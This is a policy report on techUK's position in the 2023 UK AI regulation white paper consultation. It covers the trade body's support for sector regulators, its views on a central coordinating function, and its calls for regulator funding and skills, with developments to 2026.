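# techUK's 2023 response to the UK white paper on AI regulation

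## The white paper and techUK's support for using existing regulators

On 29 March 2023 the UK Government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a statement of policy that often precedes a new law) on governing artificial intelligence. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed that the 90 or more bodies that already regulate a sector, such as finance, or an issue, such as data protection, should apply five common principles to AI within their own remits. It proposed no new AI regulator and, for the time being, no new AI law. One reason ministers gave for regulating was that, unless the government dealt with the risks, consumers, public services and businesses would be nervous of the technology and the country would miss many of its benefits.

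The principles are broad. Under the safety principle, a system should work reliably and resist attack. Transparency concerns what people can learn about when and how an organisation uses AI, and fairness rules out unlawful discrimination, among other things. Accountability means that identifiable people are responsible for a system, and redress means that people harmed by an AI decision can contest it. Regulators would at first apply the principles without a statutory duty to do so, and a government team called the central function would coordinate the regulators' work.

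techUK, the trade association for the UK technology sector, welcomed the plan the same day in *UK Government unveils its approach to regulating AI with White Paper* (2023), which also set out the timetable for its members. The government would respond to the consultation, publish a roadmap and issue the principles to regulators with initial guidance within six months. It would encourage regulators to publish their own guidance within twelve months. The plan covered large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, because they met DSIT's two criteria for AI, autonomy and adaptability. The consultation was open for twelve weeks, until 21 June 2023.

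### techUK and its response

techUK has around 1,000 members, from FTSE 100 companies to start-ups, and about two-thirds of them are small or medium-sized. Katherine Holden, who led its work on AI, gave those figures on 17 October 2023 to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). She had already appeared before MPs on 25 January, two months before the white paper, in the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) on the governance of AI. Between those dates, on 12 July, techUK's associate director for policy, Neil Ross, answered questions about regulation after Brexit in the European Scrutiny Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Much of techUK's public reasoning from that year comes from these three hearings.

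The hearings do not show which large AI developers belonged to techUK. Holden gave the example of one member, the online grocer Ocado, which had used an algorithm during the pandemic to find that it could serve another 6,000 customers a week by dropping bottled water from its vans. The omission matters a little because a firm that builds a general-purpose model may want different rules from a firm that buys one, and the hearings do not show how much weight each had in techUK's position.

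A search found no public copy of techUK's response, so its exact date, length, authors and recommendations are unknown. In February 2024, techUK's *UK Government puts forward plans to regulate AI* confirmed that the association had sent a response, one of more than 400 that the government received. On the day the white paper came out, techUK had promised to spend the following weeks gathering members' views, and invited companies to get in touch. Holden may have described part of the response in October, when she told the Lords that "our response" had listed the skills the central function would need, from auditing to AI ethics. She was talking about the white paper at the time, but she may have meant techUK's written evidence to the Lords inquiry.

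The nearest substitutes are two public statements from the weeks before the deadline. On 30 May, in *Five urgent actions needed on AI by UK Government* (2023), techUK backed a context-specific, risk-based approach. It asked ministers to sort AI issues by urgency, fund regulators' new work, settle the roles of the government's various AI bodies, teach regulators how to apply the principles, and set up an international taskforce. On 13 June its deputy chief executive, Antony Walker, spoke to the all-party parliamentary group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers. According to Big Innovation Centre's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023), he called the white paper a positive starting point and said a "federated" approach, with many regulators each handling their part, was the correct path. He compared regulating AI to running a marathon at the pace of the best runners, and said ministers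 needed to move that fast to show that their model could work. techUK is unlikely to have argued anything very different in its response, which was due eight days later.

### The position before the white paper

techUK had held most of this position for a year. In March 2022 it published *Governance for an AI future* (2022), a short paper of advice for the white paper that ministers were then drafting. It wanted requirements to rise with the level of risk, so that software for planning a supply chain, say, would escape heavy reporting. It wanted clarity about who is responsible at each stage of a system's life, from planning and procurement to everyday use. It asked the government to foster a market in AI assurance, meaning services that check and report whether a system is fair, safe or reliable. And it asked that new measures should not duplicate or contradict existing rules.

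techUK's position on existing rules was close to the model that the government later chose. It pointed out that the medicines regulator and the financial regulators already covered many AI products and understood the settings in which people used them. Equality and data protection law also applied to AI, whatever else Parliament did. techUK argued that a second layer of paperwork would hurt small firms most. But it did not ask the government to rely on existing regulators alone, and it was open to new regulation that fitted with existing rules.

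On 18 July 2022, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which handled AI regulation before DSIT, said it preferred to have existing regulators apply six principles rather than create a central AI regulator. Sue Daley, techUK's director for technology and innovation, welcomed this in *Government proposals for UK AI regulation* (2022) and urged the government to publish the full white paper soon because companies were already adapting to other countries' proposals. techUK scheduled a first meeting of members for two days later. On 27 September, techUK (2022) announced that it had submitted its response.

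That submission is easy to confuse with the 2023 one. In January, Holden told MPs about one of its requests, a map of the existing rules that apply to AI, showing where they overlap and where there are gaps. techUK's members, especially the smaller ones, faced a great deal of guidance, regulation and standards, much of it overlapping, and lacked the staff to interpret it.

When the white paper appeared, with the six principles cut to five, techUK said that the plan reflected its own recommendations. That was largely true of the reliance on existing regulators, but less true of risk tiers, which had been the first request in the 2022 paper. In October 2023 Holden was still asking for a common way to decide which uses of AI counted as high-risk. techUK has since raised the idea with individual regulators. In February 2026 it responded to a call for evidence from the Medicines and Healthcare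 products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) by proposing that lower-risk and higher-risk uses be handled separately.

### Why techUK preferred existing regulators

Holden mainly argued that existing regulators are well placed to see where a rule is missing, because they understand how organisations in their field use AI, what harm can follow and which rules already apply. She told the Lords that some regulators were well advanced, and named those for financial conduct, competition, data protection and communications.

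Such knowledge matters more if the danger of an AI system depends mainly on how it is used. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, gave the Lords the example of a language model that writes poetry and one that recommends medical treatment. Ostmann also broadly supported the white paper, and he corrected a common misreading of it by explaining that the choice was between existing regulators and something new, not between sector regulators and economy-wide ones. The existing regulators already include the competition and data protection authorities, which work across the whole economy.

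In January, Holden gave the example of live facial recognition, software that picks out faces in a crowd. She thought its use by the police raised hard questions about bias and might well need regulation, but the same technology could find a missing child. She suggested that the relevant regulators work on it together in a small group. She thought a full ban, which she saw as the main direction in Europe, risked losing the good uses along with the bad.

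Holden told MPs that this approach would also be faster, because regulators working from principles could "start tomorrow" once the white paper was out, whereas new legislation has to go through Parliament. UK Finance, the trade body for banking and finance, similarly argued in its *AI Whitepaper* (2023) that sector-by-sector guidance could adapt to new technology more easily than primary legislation.

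techUK's standing point of comparison was the European Union's AI Act, a single law for all sectors that was still a draft in 2023. In January Holden objected that the EU was regulating a definition of AI, where the UK was looking at outcomes, and that its static list of high-risk uses would need constant updating. By October she had a fresh example. The arrival of generative AI, which produces text and images, had set off "a lot of scrambling around" in the EU to revise the draft, she told the Lords, while the UK was "future-proofing" its approach.

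The example is weaker evidence than she suggested. The EU could still revise its text, which was not yet law, and the same technology had disrupted the British timetable too. The government's six-month deadline for replying had passed at the end of September. When a peer asked about the deadlines at the October hearing, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how data and AI affect society, answered that foundation models had "slightly disrupted" the work. (A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model on which many different products are built.) Holden agreed that a new road map was on its way. Ministers can change principles faster than an Act, but someone still has to turn those principles into guidance, and in 2023 that work was behind schedule.

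Ross put a more commercial case to MPs in July. techUK wanted "divergence for advantage", most obviously in data and AI, and "convergence for convenience" wherever separate British rules would gain nothing. His example of convergence was the CE mark, the label that lets electronic goods move around the European market, which he saw no good reason to replace. His example of divergence was the government's data protection bill. He said a company could start out under British rules that were somewhat more flexible than the EU's but aimed at the same outcomes, then adapt fairly easily once it grew and began to export. On AI, he thought Britain had probably chosen the right path, and a better one than the EU, provided that regulators had enough resources.

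The size of the advantage is doubtful, judging by techUK's own evidence. Ross told the same committee that regulation was a small part of a company's decision about where to locate, alongside skills, infrastructure, markets and tax. Holden had told MPs in January that the AI Act would cover any system whose outputs reached the EU, wherever its provider was based, and that many techUK members operated there. Those companies would have to meet EU rules anyway. A lighter British regime would therefore mainly help firms that sell only at home, which may be why techUK also kept asking for international alignment.

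Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, thought Holden was contradicting herself by criticising the EU and asking for harmony with it. Holden replied that she was not wholly against the EU's approach and that it would take time to see whose approach was better. She had already pointed out that the two sides took much the same ethical position on transparency and safety.

### Objections

People who followed the debate closely were split. Before Walker's appearance in June, the parliamentary group asked its online community whether the white paper struck the right balance between risks and opportunities. After rounding, 54% agreed and 47% did not. As few as 28 respondents could have produced these percentages, so the poll is weak evidence of what anyone else thought.

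Carnegie UK, a charitable foundation, instead used its June 2023 response to the consultation to urge the government to take a long-term approach based on the precautionary principle, under which authorities act against a serious threat before the evidence is complete. It declined to go through the white paper line by line because events had already overtaken the paper, including the Prime Minister's more cautious statements about AI.

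techUK does not seem to have answered Carnegie UK directly, but Holden's October evidence suggests what it would have said. She called horizon scanning, the systematic search for new technologies and risks, "fundamental". She also wanted an in-depth review of what was new about large language models before anyone gave regulators more powers, and warned against a knee-jerk response. So techUK accepted the need to look ahead. It parted from Carnegie UK over what to do in the meantime.

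Birtwistle warned the Lords about delay because regulating a technology is much harder once society and the economy depend on it, and within a year language models had gone from impressive demonstrations to parts of everyday search and office software. Greg Clark, the MP who chaired the Science and Technology Committee, was more willing to wait. PoliticsHome reported in February 2024 that he thought the EU was legislating before it knew what legislation it needed. He favoured speeding up UK regulation if companies failed to comply with regulators or a gap in regulators' powers emerged.

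The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism is more awkward for techUK because the institute shared its starting point. Birtwistle saw many advantages in regulating AI close to the point of use. He had told MPs in July that an algorithm that recommends Netflix shows needs a different amount of regulation from one that recommends prisoners for parole. But he described the conditions for success as "pretty high". Regulators need money, adequate legal powers and someone to coordinate them, and together they must cover every area where AI matters. The institute's research that summer strongly indicated that the UK did not yet meet these conditions.

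Coverage is the condition that existing regulators cannot meet through their own efforts. Birtwistle pointed out that the UK has no regulator for recruitment or employment, and none for the central government offices that administer benefits and tax. Most regulators also have authority over organisations that use AI but not over those that develop it. The MHRA is an exception, but only within its own field. It could tell the developer of a foundation model to prevent discrimination in a medical device built on that model, but it could do nothing about the model's other uses.

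Holden conceded much of this. When a peer asked whether all the regulators approached the ethical risks in the same way, she said "probably not at this stage". She said some lacked the capacity and others had not thought about AI at all. She maintained that the UK's approach was right but would succeed only if regulators could do the job. For sectors that no regulator covered, techUK's answer was the map of existing rules. In January Holden had suggested that a body such as the government's Office for AI could then bring the relevant regulators together, perhaps with one taking the lead. That would work where remits overlap or nearly meet, but it would not help much in recruitment, which has no regulator.

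techUK and the institute drew opposite conclusions about developers from the unpredictable uses of general-purpose systems. techUK had argued in 2022 that companies making these systems cannot predict what customers will use them for, so a framework that emphasised only developers would give them too much responsibility. Birtwistle thought this wide and unpredictable use was the reason to regulate developers, because their decisions create risks in many sectors at once and a regulator confined to one sector cannot deal with those risks at the source.

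techUK was asking for a division of responsibility, which is a long way from an exemption, and it wrote eight months before ChatGPT came out. By October 2023 the institute had the better of this argument. Holden's reply was that the central function could take a view of the whole supply chain and work out which regulator should handle a problem, and this still assumes that one of them can.

David Leslie, also of the Turing Institute, had made a related complaint at the parliamentary group's June meeting, saying that the white paper treated the private sector as if it were all the same, although small firms often depend on a few very large ones for services. techUK represents companies of both sizes, but its public statements in 2023 did not address this point.

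In *Response to the UK’s March 2023 White Paper*, the academics Charlesworth, Fotheringham and colleagues (2023) argued that the model would fragment regulation and leave in place the patchwork of legal requirements that the government itself had identified as a problem. Smaller techUK members would have recognised this criticism, and Holden had described much the same patchwork to MPs in January. She proposed common guidance on how to apply the five principles and a shared definition of high-risk AI, because regulators who each defined high risk in their own way "would cause considerable confusion". No regulator could supply either alone, so techUK's support for using existing regulators came to depend heavily on the central function.

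## A central function to coordinate regulators and assess AI risks

The government's July 2022 proposals included only a small coordination layer, and many of the 130 or more organisations and individuals who responded wanted much more. In the white paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology therefore set out a longer list of jobs that officials inside government would do to support regulators, without replacing them. It called these jobs "central functions", though techUK and others soon spoke of a single "central function".

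The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) already did some of this work. Its members, the regulators for competition, data protection, finance and communications, look out for new technologies together and publish papers on algorithms. The DRCF (2023) welcomed the white paper's recognition that regulators needed to coordinate closely. DSIT valued the forum but did not think it could run the whole framework, a role it was never meant to have.

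### The seven tasks

The white paper listed seven tasks for the central function. The text of techUK's response was not available for this report, so the last column of the table bases techUK's view of each task on Holden's evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee in October 2023 and her article of 21 November, *Beyond the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

| Task | What the government planned | What techUK said |
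|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and evaluation | Measure whether the framework reduces risks without holding back innovation, and advise ministers on changes | No specific request |
| Coherent use of the five principles | Write guidance for regulators, spot conflicts between their interpretations and help to resolve the serious ones | Among the most urgent tasks |
| Cross-sector risk assessment (the central risk function) | Keep a register of AI risks, rank them and find those that no regulator covers | Add a common way to identify high-risk uses; review centrally what is new about large language models |
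| Support for innovators | Help firms through the rules, partly with a "sandbox" in which they try out products with regulators' support | No specific request |
| Education and awareness | Guide businesses and inform the public | Firms need advice on adopting AI, and Holden knew of no government hub that met this need |
| Horizon scanning | Watch for new developments and pass emerging risks to the risk team | Essential, wherever it sits (October); the central function needs the resources to do it (November) |
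| International compatibility | Track how UK rules fit with foreign rules and technical standards | Global standards are fundamental |

The central risk function was one of seven tasks, but several of the others depended on it. Horizon scanning would identify new risks for it. Its staff would rank these against the risks already on the register and work out which regulator should deal with each. If a risk fell within several regulators' remits, they would bring those regulators together and encourage joint guidance. If it fell outside every remit, they would suggest a remedy, such as widening one regulator's remit. The monitoring team would assess whether the framework was limiting risks.

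DSIT gave the risk team a broad remit, including "high impact but low probability" dangers such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. DSIT also wrote that a pro-innovation approach meant "tolerating a certain degree of risk", so the team would have to advise on which risks to leave alone. techUK similarly asked ministers to sort AI issues by urgency. Walker complained in June 2023 that the public debate mixed up deepfakes and biased data with long-term, hypothetical dangers.

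### What techUK wanted first

Holden thought that the list was too long for a new team and that the government should decide which tasks were critical. She gave priority to common guidance on the principles and a shared framework for high-risk uses, because both would help keep regulators from duplicating each other's rules or leaving gaps between them.

The government's list already included the guidance but not the high-risk framework, at least in the form Holden wanted. A risk register records dangers, such as discrimination or fraud, whereas she wanted a way to sort uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or planning deliveries. With such a framework, a company can look up its own product and see how much scrutiny to expect.

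This request is slightly at odds with techUK's criticism of the EU for keeping a static list of high-risk uses. It is also in tension with the white paper, in which DSIT said that some variation between regulators was to be "expected and encouraged". The most likely way to reconcile these positions is for the centre to set the criteria and for each regulator to apply them in its own field. Holden seemed to mean this in November, when she asked ministers to explain how they would decide that an application was high-risk but also counted "determining high risk applications within their remit" among the regulators' jobs. She did not suggest criteria, which would be hard to set, and two regulators could still apply the same broad test differently.

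Her other suggestion was to review the work regulators already did. Nearly all of them did some form of horizon scanning, she said, so the central function could build on that. She also wanted to know how the function would divide the work with three existing government bodies: the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the Office for AI and the Frontier AI Taskforce, which studied the most advanced models.

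Lord Hall, a member of the committee, worried that the results of horizon scanning done in many places might never reach the people who needed them. Holden agreed that the government had to make clear who was responsible, though techUK did not mind which body it chose. At the same hearing, Ostmann warned of risks that nobody deals with because each regulator assumes another is handling them.

### Independence from ministers

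Holden said techUK's members wanted the central function to be "meaningfully independent of the political cycle" and of ministers' briefs, and to report almost directly to Parliament. A general election was approaching, and she said "anything could happen". Members wanted the function to have a mandate to continue whoever won, because stable rules would give companies the confidence to invest in the UK.

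She conceded that making the function independent by putting it on a statutory footing would take more resources and parliamentary time. That is awkward for techUK, which had favoured the white paper partly because regulators could start work without waiting for Parliament.

Her fellow witnesses supported her. Birtwistle could not see many disadvantages in independence, and Ostmann said that regulators had pressed for it when the Alan Turing Institute interviewed them about shared capacity for regulating AI. But Birtwistle had also told the committee that regulators cannot fix gaps outside their powers, and that the central function would need a "priority line" into government policy-making. Unlike a team inside a department, which already has that line, an independent body would have to establish one, perhaps through a duty on ministers to answer its reports.

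DSIT wanted the central function to begin inside government so that the department could review the whole system as it went along, but said that an independent body might be better in the longer term. According to techUK's summary of the timetable, the government would decide in an updated roadmap after the first year.

It is unclear whether techUK's response asked for the central function to be independent. Eight days before the deadline, according to Big Innovation Centre's record, Walker urged ministers to fund initial work on the function "within Government", adding "who knows what that might turn into". This is compatible with Holden's position four months later if techUK wanted a government team first and an independent body afterwards, although the emphasis had shifted.

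### An illustration: a lender's chatbot

A hypothetical lender's chatbot illustrates what the central function would do and where it might fail. The chatbot, on the lender's website, explains loans and helps customers who have fallen behind on repayments. It runs on a foundation model from another company that has no other connection with finance. Ostmann gave the Lords a similar example, saying that a financial firm's chatbot might rely on something like ChatGPT.

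At least three regulators have an interest in the chatbot even before it is used. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how the lender treats its customers. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, which may apply to both companies. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) deals with discrimination. The white paper also gave a hypothetical example, in which an insurer had delayed an AI product because it could not work out which rules to follow. DSIT's solution was joint guidance from the same three regulators, and the lender would need something similar. The central function would bring the regulators together and point out any conflicts, but it could not make them agree. If one was busy with other work, the lender might wait a long time.

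The lender would then need to know whether its chatbot counted as high-risk. Under techUK's proposal, all three regulators would start from the same criteria. Suppose general information counts as low-risk under those criteria, and advice to people in debt as high-risk. The lender launches the chatbot to explain interest rates, but customers begin asking it which bills to pay first. Its use has changed without any change to the software, so the classification made at launch would be out of date unless someone reviewed it.

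The lender also wants to know how the developer tested the model, and whether it works as well for people who write in imperfect English. The FCA can hold the lender responsible for the chatbot's answers, but it probably has no authority over the developer. The ICO can question the developer, but only about personal data. Holden expected the central function to work out which regulator should act, but here it might well find that none could obtain the test results. It could then only recommend a change in the law, and DSIT had said in the white paper that it was too soon to change how the law divides responsibility between developers and users.

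Suppose the chatbot does give worse repayment options to customers with poor English, and a housing association using the same model receives similar complaints. The FCA sees the first set of complaints and another regulator sees the second. The central risk function is meant to identify their common cause, but it can do so only if regulators share what they know. Ostmann said regulators found sharing information very difficult, and thought legislation could solve this relatively easily.

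### A hub for business, or a convener of regulators

A company in the lender's position might care more about having somewhere to ask questions than about how regulators coordinate. The Confederation of British Industry (CBI), which represents employers, proposed an AI Governance Hub in *AI regulation*, its own response to the consultation. This cross-regulatory body would be the first stop for questions about the rules. techUK had contributed to the CBI's views, and the two requests fit together fairly well. The hub would help the lender before launch, while techUK's central function would do more to address the shared definition and the common fault in the model. Without agreed guidance, the hub could do little more than pass on three different answers.

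UK Finance saw the central function as a body to convene and coordinate regulators, which was about as much as the white paper's plan allowed. Regulators get their powers from Parliament, and DSIT promised to respect their independence, so a team of officials could not give them orders without a new statute. The white paper therefore used only mild verbs, such as "support", "encourage" and "identify", to describe the function's work.

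Persuasion had some effect in April 2024, when twelve regulators published plans for AI because the Secretary of State had asked them to. techUK called this the first significant milestone since the government's response. But each plan dealt with the regulator's own sector, and it would be much harder to persuade three regulators to settle a disagreement about, for example, a lender's chatbot.

### What the government built

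In October 2023, before the government had replied to the consultation, Birtwistle told the Lords that the Office for AI, then a team within DSIT, was setting up the risk function. The government published its response in February 2024 under the same title as the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. In the foreword, the Secretary of State wrote that "we have set up a central function" and that the government was recruiting a multidisciplinary team to assess risks across sectors.

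The function was probably still incomplete. The CBI's *Next steps on AI regulation in the UK* quoted the government as having "started developing" it, and techUK's chief executive was still calling for ministers to get it "up and running". The government also promised a steering committee of representatives from government and regulators to coordinate how the principles were used. The function stayed inside DSIT, without the independence that techUK's members wanted.

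techUK's summary of the February announcements mentions no common definition of high-risk uses. The government instead distinguished narrow systems, which it left to sector regulators, from highly capable general-purpose models, for which it was considering binding requirements. That sorts AI by what a model can do, and a company that wanted to know whether its recruitment software was high-risk would learn nothing from it.

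The CBI came closer to getting its hub when the DRCF ran a pilot AI and Digital Hub, which gave innovators free, informal advice from several regulators at once. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *DRCF AI Digital Hub pilot report* (2025), the forum concluded in October 2025 that such a service could be of significant value to innovators and regulators. The pilot was narrower than the CBI's proposal because the forum has only four members. The EHRC is not one of them, so the lender would have had to take its discrimination question elsewhere.

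By November 2025 ministers were describing coordination differently. Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* quotes Baroness Lloyd, a DSIT minister, telling the Lords that month that a proposed AI Growth Lab would cover all sectors and let regulators collaborate. She was referring to sandboxes, one of the seven tasks. Sandboxes are for testing products, and do not provide a risk register or determine who is responsible for a foundation model.

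In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) gave overall AI strategy to a new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office, chaired by Lord Vallance. The AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI for the government, moved there too. The announcement covered growth, public services and the use of AI in government, but did not mention coordinating regulators.

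Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported on 11 September that the business department had taken over AI growth, investment and infrastructure, and that the culture department would be responsible for the ICO. Ministers had still not allocated a "small number of policy areas", and some staff did not know where they would work. There is no public information on where the central function's team went or whether the steering committee still meets. Holden had worried in 2023 that the function would change whenever ministers' briefs did. A body with its own statute would have been easier to track through the reorganisation.

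## Skills and money for regulators

A central function can bring regulators together, but this achieves little unless they have staff who understand AI. Each regulator would have to turn the five principles into guidance and, as Holden noted in November 2023, keep up with new AI developments in its field. In May, techUK had called the extra work "a significant new requirement" and wanted the Treasury to pay for it.

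AI is hard for regulators partly because many British rules specify outcomes and let firms choose the technology. Ostmann told the Communications and Digital Committee that the FCA's rules for financial firms usually work this way. A regulator can often enforce such a rule without knowing much about how a product was built. He thought AI, and language models in particular, could disrupt this approach. If a bank's model turns down more applicants from one part of the country, for example, the regulator may need specialists to study the training data and test results to find out why.

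Regulators' readiness depended largely on how much AI they had already dealt with. By October 2023 the ICO, the data protection regulator, had issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over its chatbot, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had published a report on foundation models. Other regulators had barely started. Holden did not think all regulators needed the same expertise, but she wanted everyone, inside and outside government, to have a basic understanding of AI.

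At a workshop held on 22 May 2023 by the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, a research programme, regulators themselves said they were short of technical experts on AI. In *AI Regulation Proposals*, the hub's response to the consultation, Krook concluded that the planned regulatory sandbox would not work well unless regulators recruited such experts. Ostmann heard much the same at a round table with regulators, where the need for money "came out very strongly".

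Sulabh Soral of Deloitte was more confident, telling the parliamentary group in June that the UK already had the strong regulatory bodies that a pro-innovation approach needs, according to Big Innovation Centre. He may well have been right about their legal standing and general competence, but a regulator can have both and still have no staff who can examine an AI model.

### What techUK asked for in 2023

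Holden's remark to the Lords about "our response" is the best clue to what techUK said about skills in its response to the white paper. She almost certainly meant that response. She cannot have meant written evidence to the Lords inquiry, because the witness list in the House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) shows that techUK gave only oral evidence. She is also unlikely to have meant techUK's submission of September 2022, because she was discussing the white paper's plan for a central function, which came later.

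The response probably called for people with experience in auditing, risk management, privacy, security, law, AI ethics, stakeholder engagement and standards. Holden also mentioned an understanding of civil society's concerns and practical experience of putting AI to use. These skills were listed for the central function, though a large regulator would need most of them too. She mentioned no staff numbers or sums of money from the response.

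techUK's public call for money on 30 May did not include a figure either. techUK asked the Treasury to commit funds at once, both for individual regulators and for the issues that fall between them. It wanted the money to cover coordination and horizon scanning as well. It also offered to help set up a forum in which specialists in AI ethics from industry, universities and government would teach regulators how to put principles into practice. Two weeks later Walker repeated the request for funding to the parliamentary group.

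At the same meeting, Roger Taylor, an adviser to the consultancy Accenture, explained why businesses would want better-funded regulators. Regulation works, he said, when companies know what is expected of them. If regulators lack the resources to make the rules clear, companies have to do that work themselves, and less responsible competitors benefit from the confusion.

Charlesworth and colleagues doubted that regulators would have the skills to provide such clarity under the white paper's model. In their response, they argued that the model offered no route to "sufficiently addressing the digital capabilities gap". They also saw a danger of deskilling, the loss of expertise that can follow when people rely on automated tools. The money and training techUK requested would narrow the gap, but its requests did not address deskilling. A regulator that hires specialists and then hands much of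 their work to software could be short of expertise again.

Shortly before the consultation closed, co-author Sanchez-Graells pointed out that most of the government's new investment was not going to regulators. Ministers had announced an initial £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce, later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, while the "resource-strained regulators" who had to write the guidance were still waiting for funding.

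By October Holden had also told the Communications and Digital Committee that techUK was open to secondments, placement schemes, advisory committees and rotating seats as ways to find expertise without hiring all of it. She was speaking mainly of the central function, but regulators could use the same methods. Secondments make sense when the government cannot match the salaries that AI companies pay. However, the expert eventually returns to their employer, and an expert on loan from a company may end up advising on rules that apply to that company. Placements from universities would reduce this conflict of interest.

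Ostmann suggested ways to reduce regulators' work. He wanted a shared framework for gathering information from AI companies, because both sides would waste a great deal of effort if every regulator approached companies separately with its own questions. He also thought that independent certification of AI systems could take a lot of the burden off regulators. Holden agreed about standards and auditing. But Ostmann acknowledged that regulators would still need enough expertise to judge whether a certificate was meaningful, so certification could replace some routine checking but not the specialists.

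Only Birtwistle offered a figure. He said that regulators in industries where people rely on them for safety, such as aviation, medicines, food and rail, received "tens of millions of pounds per year". He thought this was the right frame of reference for AI whether one body regulated it or many. When Baroness Featherstone asked the witnesses to put a figure on the resources needed, Holden replied that Birtwistle's range "seems to be the ballpark". Her answer was offhand and followed a discussion of the central function, so she may have meant only that function's needs.

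Holden told the committee that she hoped the Chancellor's Autumn Statement in November would include the money. On 21 November she publicly asked for "sufficient funding" in the statement, again without naming a sum. She argued that many of the 90 or more regulators would need money and expertise to do their new jobs to a high standard.

### The £10 million

In February 2024, as part of its reply to the consultation, the government announced £10 million for regulators, for new tools and research. The UK Government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* gave a headline figure of "over £100 million", but this also included research funding, and techUK noted that £80 million of it was for nine AI research hubs. techUK welcomed the £10 million and asked how and where the government would allocate it.

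Split equally among 90 regulators, £10 million comes to about £111,000 each. A regulator with a budget of £20 million a year, the low end of Birtwistle's range, spends that much in two days. The government never meant to split the money equally, and the comparison is a little unfair because Birtwistle's figure covers everything a regulator does, from inspections to legal costs, while the £10 million was for AI alone and came on top of existing budgets. However, the £10 million was a single sum, while Birtwistle's figure was for annual funding.

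Greg Clark's committee, by then called the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, made a more realistic calculation in May 2024. According to the law firm Wiggin, it divided the money among the 14 regulators most concerned, about £714,000 each, and found that each share equalled roughly 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover, which implies a turnover of about £8.4 billion.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the £10 million "clearly insufficient to meet the challenge" in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). Its comparison with Microsoft does not show how much regulators need, which depends on how many products they must examine and how difficult the work is. The comparison is more relevant to recruitment and court cases, where a regulator may have to compete with a company of that size. The committee also cited regulators' workload.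 Ofcom, the communications regulator, was preparing its response to AI while taking on broad new powers under the Online Safety Act 2023, and other regulators would have to carry out investigations that take a lot of staff time.

Tech Monitor reported that the MPs wanted the next government to agree further support with the regulators, "commensurate to the scale of the task". They also suggested considering a one-off or regular levy on industry to supplement or replace Treasury funding. A regular levy would give regulators a steadier income than a one-off fund. It would also move the cost from taxpayers to companies, probably including some techUK members, whereas techUK had asked the Treasury to pay.

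Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, defended the fund before a Lords committee. According to the UK Parliament transcript, she said that the government was supporting regulators "not just with words but with actions", then cited the £10 million. The House of Lords report, published the same month as the announcement, had been less positive about the government's progress. It supported the white paper's approach, but said this would work only if regulators were "properly resourced and empowered".

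### The regulators' plans of April 2024

On 30 April 2024, twelve regulators published plans that showed more clearly where the money was needed. The government had asked each regulator to explain how it was applying the principles, what risks it saw in its field, what it could already do about them and what it would do over the next twelve months. techUK treated the plans as a test of whether the government could deliver the coordination and expertise that industry had called for.

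techUK found the most complete plans where it expected them, among the four members of the DRCF. The CMA concentrated on consumers and the market for foundation models, and Ofcom on online safety. The ICO and the FCA presented AI largely as business as usual, which techUK took as a sign that they already knew the field. The energy regulator, Ofgem, produced only a light update while it consulted on AI, and the Office for Product Safety and Standards had not yet published a plan.

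By contrast, techUK saw a "desperate need" for more resources at two other regulators, the equality regulator (EHRC) and the medicines regulator (MHRA). The EHRC acknowledged its important role in preventing harm from AI but said it lacked the capacity for the new work. The MHRA had the equivalent of about three full-time employees working on AI as a medical device, and expected to have 7.5 within a year. techUK thought even that many was "highly unlikely to meet growing demand", given how many companies wanted to sell AI tools for health and care.

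Split equally among 14 regulators, the £10 million fund would have given the MHRA £714,000, or about £159,000 for each of its 4.5 additional posts. That would probably have covered the salaries for a year, perhaps longer, after which the agency would have had to find the money elsewhere. techUK similarly wrote that the fund would help with "discrete projects" but was "not an uplift in overall funding". techUK did not report which regulators had received money by then, or what they had spent it on.

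techUK then proposed a fallback. If there was to be no immediate increase in funding, it said, the government should help regulators to pool experts and share computing power. This would suit a small regulator that needs a machine-learning specialist for a few weeks a year. It would do less for the MHRA, which has a steady flow of products to deal with and needs people who know both AI and medicine. A pool also has to draw its experts from somewhere, and the regulators with the most to lend were busy with their own plans.

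### Capacity in 2026

Ministers still accept that regulators need skills. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, the government's speaker said that effective regulation depended on regulators, and the workforce in general, being able to understand the risks (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This is close to what techUK argued three years earlier, but it does not show how many specialists regulators now employ.

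techUK's submission to the MHRA in February 2026 offers more detail, at least about one regulator. The agency had asked in December 2025 for views on how to regulate AI in healthcare, and techUK collected its members' opinions through forums and a round table with MHRA officials. Its members wanted significant reform, but techUK warned that any streamlined system would depend on the MHRA "having sufficient capability and clarity" to give consistent and timely guidance. In its summary of the submission, techUK added that the agency would need enough capacity to deal with a coming influx of AI products.

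Some of techUK's proposals would reduce the MHRA's workload. A faster route for low-risk tools would mean fewer long assessments, and clearer definitions would keep some products from being classed as medical devices. Others would add to it. techUK wanted less emphasis on large packages of evidence before a product goes on sale and more on monitoring it afterwards, because an AI system's performance can change as patients, data or working practices change. Manufacturers would do most of the monitoring, for example by tracking how often a tool misses a disease, and poor results would trigger a review. But the MHRA would presumably still need people to set the thresholds, check the results and decide when to step in.

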